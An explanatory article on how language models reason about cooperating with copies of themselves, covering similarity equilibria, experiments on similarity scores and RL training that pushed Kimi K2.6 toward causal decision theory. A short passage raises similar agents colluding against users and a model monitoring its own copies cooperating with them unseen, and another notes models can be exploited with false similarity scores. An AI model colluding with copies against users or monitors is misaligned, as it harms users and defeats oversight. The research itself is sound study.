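Cooperation doesn't by itself show evidential reasoning, because a CDT agent that cares enough about its twin will also cooperate, as Schwarz pointed out. To identify the motive, Kundu and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Concern for the model's own payoff was common throughout. As the score rose, models more often argued that players who reason alike will choose alike, and this argument appeared in up to 96% of the answers. They rarely mentioned the total payoff of both players. This suggests that most of the cooperation was selfish, provided that the written reasoning reflects what determined the choice.

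*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points towards the other motive for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is caring about the other model's interests. In the experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol could trade benefits for itself against benefits for another model. Its generosity towards instances very close to itself, such as its own "continuation", fitted a causal model that included this motive. It also became more generous with credits and preferred tasks when its actions were public, which suggests concern for its reputation. A model that cares about its copies would help them even if its choices were uncorrelated with theirs, whereas a model that relies on the correlation would stop.

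### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues defined a "similarity equilibrium" based on the models' reasoning. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability $b$.

For a symmetric game with two players, let $u(x, y)$ be the payoff from playing strategy $x$ against strategy $y$. A strategy $s$ that both players use is a $b$-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative $s'$,

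$$u(s, s) \ge u\big(s',\; b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\big)$$

The second argument on the right is a mixture in which the other player switches to $s'$ with probability $b$ and otherwise plays $s$. At $b = 0$, the condition is that of a symmetric Nash equilibrium. At $b = 1$, the players always switch together, so $s$ must be the best strategy when both players use it.

Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and each gets 2. A player who considers defecting expects to get 1 with probability $b$ and 3 otherwise, which averages $3 - 2b$. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if $b \geq 1/2$, and the only one if $b > 1/2$. More generally, each player's payoff in equilibrium is below that of the best common strategy by at most $(1-b)$ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. With payoffs from 0 to 3 and $b = 0.9$, the shortfall is at most 0.3.

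Two players can act alike every time even when $b$ is zero. For example, two programs that cooperate whatever happens will always match, but if one of them changed, the other would not. A record of matching answers therefore can't establish $b$. Similarly, an FDT agent couldn't use such a record to determine whether its opponent shared its decision function or only behaved the same way.

Kundu and colleagues offer the definition as a description of how models behave, not how they should behave. A causal decision theorist would reject it for any $b$ that reflects only a correlation. Some games have no similarity equilibrium when $b$ is between 0 and 1. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can come to cooperate without a similarity score, by treating their own choices as evidence about the world that contains them. Kundu and colleagues also mention later work by Meulemans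 and others (2026), in which language models infer similarity from past interactions.

### Scores that mean nothing

If a model cooperates because of a similarity score, its choice should depend on where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including tests of moral judgment, a set of Newcomblike problems and sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified agreement between random sequences as irrelevant, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when that score was 100%.

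The researchers then calculated real scores by comparing the models' answers, and had the models play each other. Each player received 1 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. Players averaged 1.73 when the scores came from the moral questions, but only 1.02 when they came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, because the models' answers to it differed so much that they nearly always defected.

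The exam result changed when the models judged similarity themselves. After reading another model's answers and explanations, they tended to find it very similar to themselves, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. This improvement depended on a generous judgment of similarity. Someone could exploit such a model by giving it a false similarity score, or by writing explanations in its style and then defecting.

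More cooperation between models isn't always good for people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users. Anthropic says that using a model to monitor copies of itself may be harder if the monitor and the copy can cooperate without communicating.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

These experiments measured models after their developers had finished training them. A 2026 experiment tested whether further training could change a model's decision theory. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in twin prisoner's dilemmas.

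They wrote 32 prompts, each telling Kimi that the other player was another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair decide whether to hold their price or cut it. In another, each player names a color, and warm colors count as cooperation. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognized the game. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. In half of the prompts, a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got −1, so all four payoffs were 1 lower than in earlier sections. In the other half, a lone defector got 10.

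At each step of training, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 answers to that prompt. The training then made answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose $k$ of the 16 answers cooperate, and a lone defector gets 2. A cooperating answer earns 1 against each of the other $k - 1$ cooperators and loses 1 against each of the $16 - k$ defectors. A defecting answer earns 2 against each of the $k$ cooperators and nothing against the other defectors. Their average scores are

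$$\text{cooperate: } \frac{(k-1) - (16-k)}{15} = \frac{2k - 17}{15} \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } \frac{2k}{15}$$

The defecting answer scores 17/15, or about 1.13, more than the cooperating one in every mixed group:

| Cooperating answers | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

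The group's average is the share of answers that cooperate. If one answer changes from cooperation to defection, its score rises by 1 and the group's average falls by 1/16. The training compares answers within a group, so it rewards the change even though a model earns 0 if it always defects and 1 if it always cooperates. In the prompts where a lone defector gets 10, the gap is larger, at $(8k + 17)/15$. Kimi is left unchanged only when all the answers in a group agree, because every score then equals the average.

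As with the policy-gradient learner in the Newcomb bandit, the comparison leaves out that changing the model's weights changes all the answers.

Pairing the answers off, instead of comparing each with all the others, would have made the results noisier. In a group of two cooperators and two defectors, for example, the cooperators might happen to be paired with each other, and they would then score higher than the defectors in that round.

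Training ran for 70 steps, by which time Kimi's behavior had converged. On the prompt about the stallholders, for example, Kimi argued at steps 1 and 35 that the other instance would reach the same conclusion, so it held its price. At step 70, it argued that slashing the price was better whatever the other instance did, and slashed it.

### Is defecting against a copy a sign of CDT?

An EDT agent may also defect in this game, depending on what it knows about itself. Two instances with the same weights have the same probability $P$ of cooperating, but each makes its own random choice. Suppose the model is unsure what $P$ is, and its beliefs about $P$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$. If it cooperates, it should think a high $P$ more likely. Cooperating rather than defecting therefore raises the probability that the copy cooperates by

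$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[P^2]}{\mathbb{E}[P]} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-P]} = \frac{v}{m(1-m)}$$

When a lone defector gets 2, EDT recommends cooperation only if the other player's probability of cooperating is more than one half higher when the model cooperates than when it defects. If the model thinks it either always cooperates or always defects, this difference is 1 and it should cooperate. If it considers every cooperation probability $P$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, the difference is only one third and it should defect. A model that knew its exact cooperation rate from earlier tests should also defect, just as it should take both boxes in the Newcomb bandit.

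Kimi's behavior alone therefore doesn't show whether it came to reason more causally. One reader of the results, who generally prefers FDT, thought that even FDT should probably recommend defection in this setting. Questions outside the training games provide stronger evidence.

### Effects on Kimi's opinions

The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. Before training, when it named another theory, it mostly named FDT or UDT rather than EDT.

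On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so Kimi hadn't merely learned to defect in one familiar game. It still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, which suggests that it understood what the theories recommend.

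The researchers emphasize that they have shown only that such an effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it with as few resources as they could, and think it very unlikely that developers will train their models in games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In more ordinary tasks with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, although the total amount of training may be far greater. Developers might easily cancel the effect by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of its size in practice. Comparing Kimi with a copy trained for as long on unrelated games would also help, since reinforcement learning may shift a model's opinions for other reasons.

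One countermeasure they suggest is to teach the model to choose the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow. When a lone defector gets 2, that policy is always to cooperate, so there are no defecting answers to reward. But this doesn't work for every payoff. If a lone defector gets 10 and every instance cooperates with probability $p$, each earns an average of

$$p^2 - p(1-p) + 10p(1-p) = 9p - 8p^2$$

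This is highest at $p = 9/16$, where it is about 2.5, compared with 1 for always cooperating. To achieve this, the model would have to randomize, but training would reward the answers that happened to defect. The researchers propose giving the model random numbers from an outside source so that it doesn't have to learn to randomize internally. This should help only while the model reliably follows the numbers, because training would still reward any answer that defected when it was supposed to cooperate.

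They also consider instructing the model to reason by CDT during such training. The model might then learn to reason this way only when instructed to. But if some of the reasoning carries over when the instruction is absent, the instruction could produce the defections that the training reinforces.

### Opinions that depend on the question

The effect of training on Kimi's answers depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered "yes" in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never answered "yes", before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in that game. In its reasoning, it convinced itself that most of the forum's users are right to favor cooperation. The effect was intermediate on a DTBench question that mentions the popularity of one-boxing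 on LessWrong, where answers favoring CDT rose from 11.8% to 25.4%.

An informal test of Claude Fable 5 found a similar dependence on other people's opinions. The model took both boxes when asked about Newcomb's problem in the usual way, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Yet it had named FDT, which favors one box, as the correct theory every time. Its answer may therefore be partly a guess about what experts or its developers would say.

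The prompt's wording also affected whether models cooperated in Kundu and colleagues' games. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same comparison by differences instead of similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had stopped cooperating at the highest scores, but it cooperated at those scores too once the prompt named a source for the score.

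This makes it hard to use a model's stated theory to predict how it will treat its copies. Before training, Kimi's behavior varied with the story around the game, and the researchers chose their prompts to cover a range of cooperation rates. Kundu and colleagues also awarded only imaginary points in their games, and their prompts drew attention to the similarity between the players. A better test would give copies of a model ordinary work, not presented as a game, in which each could take more than its share of a limited resource, such as requests to a shared service.
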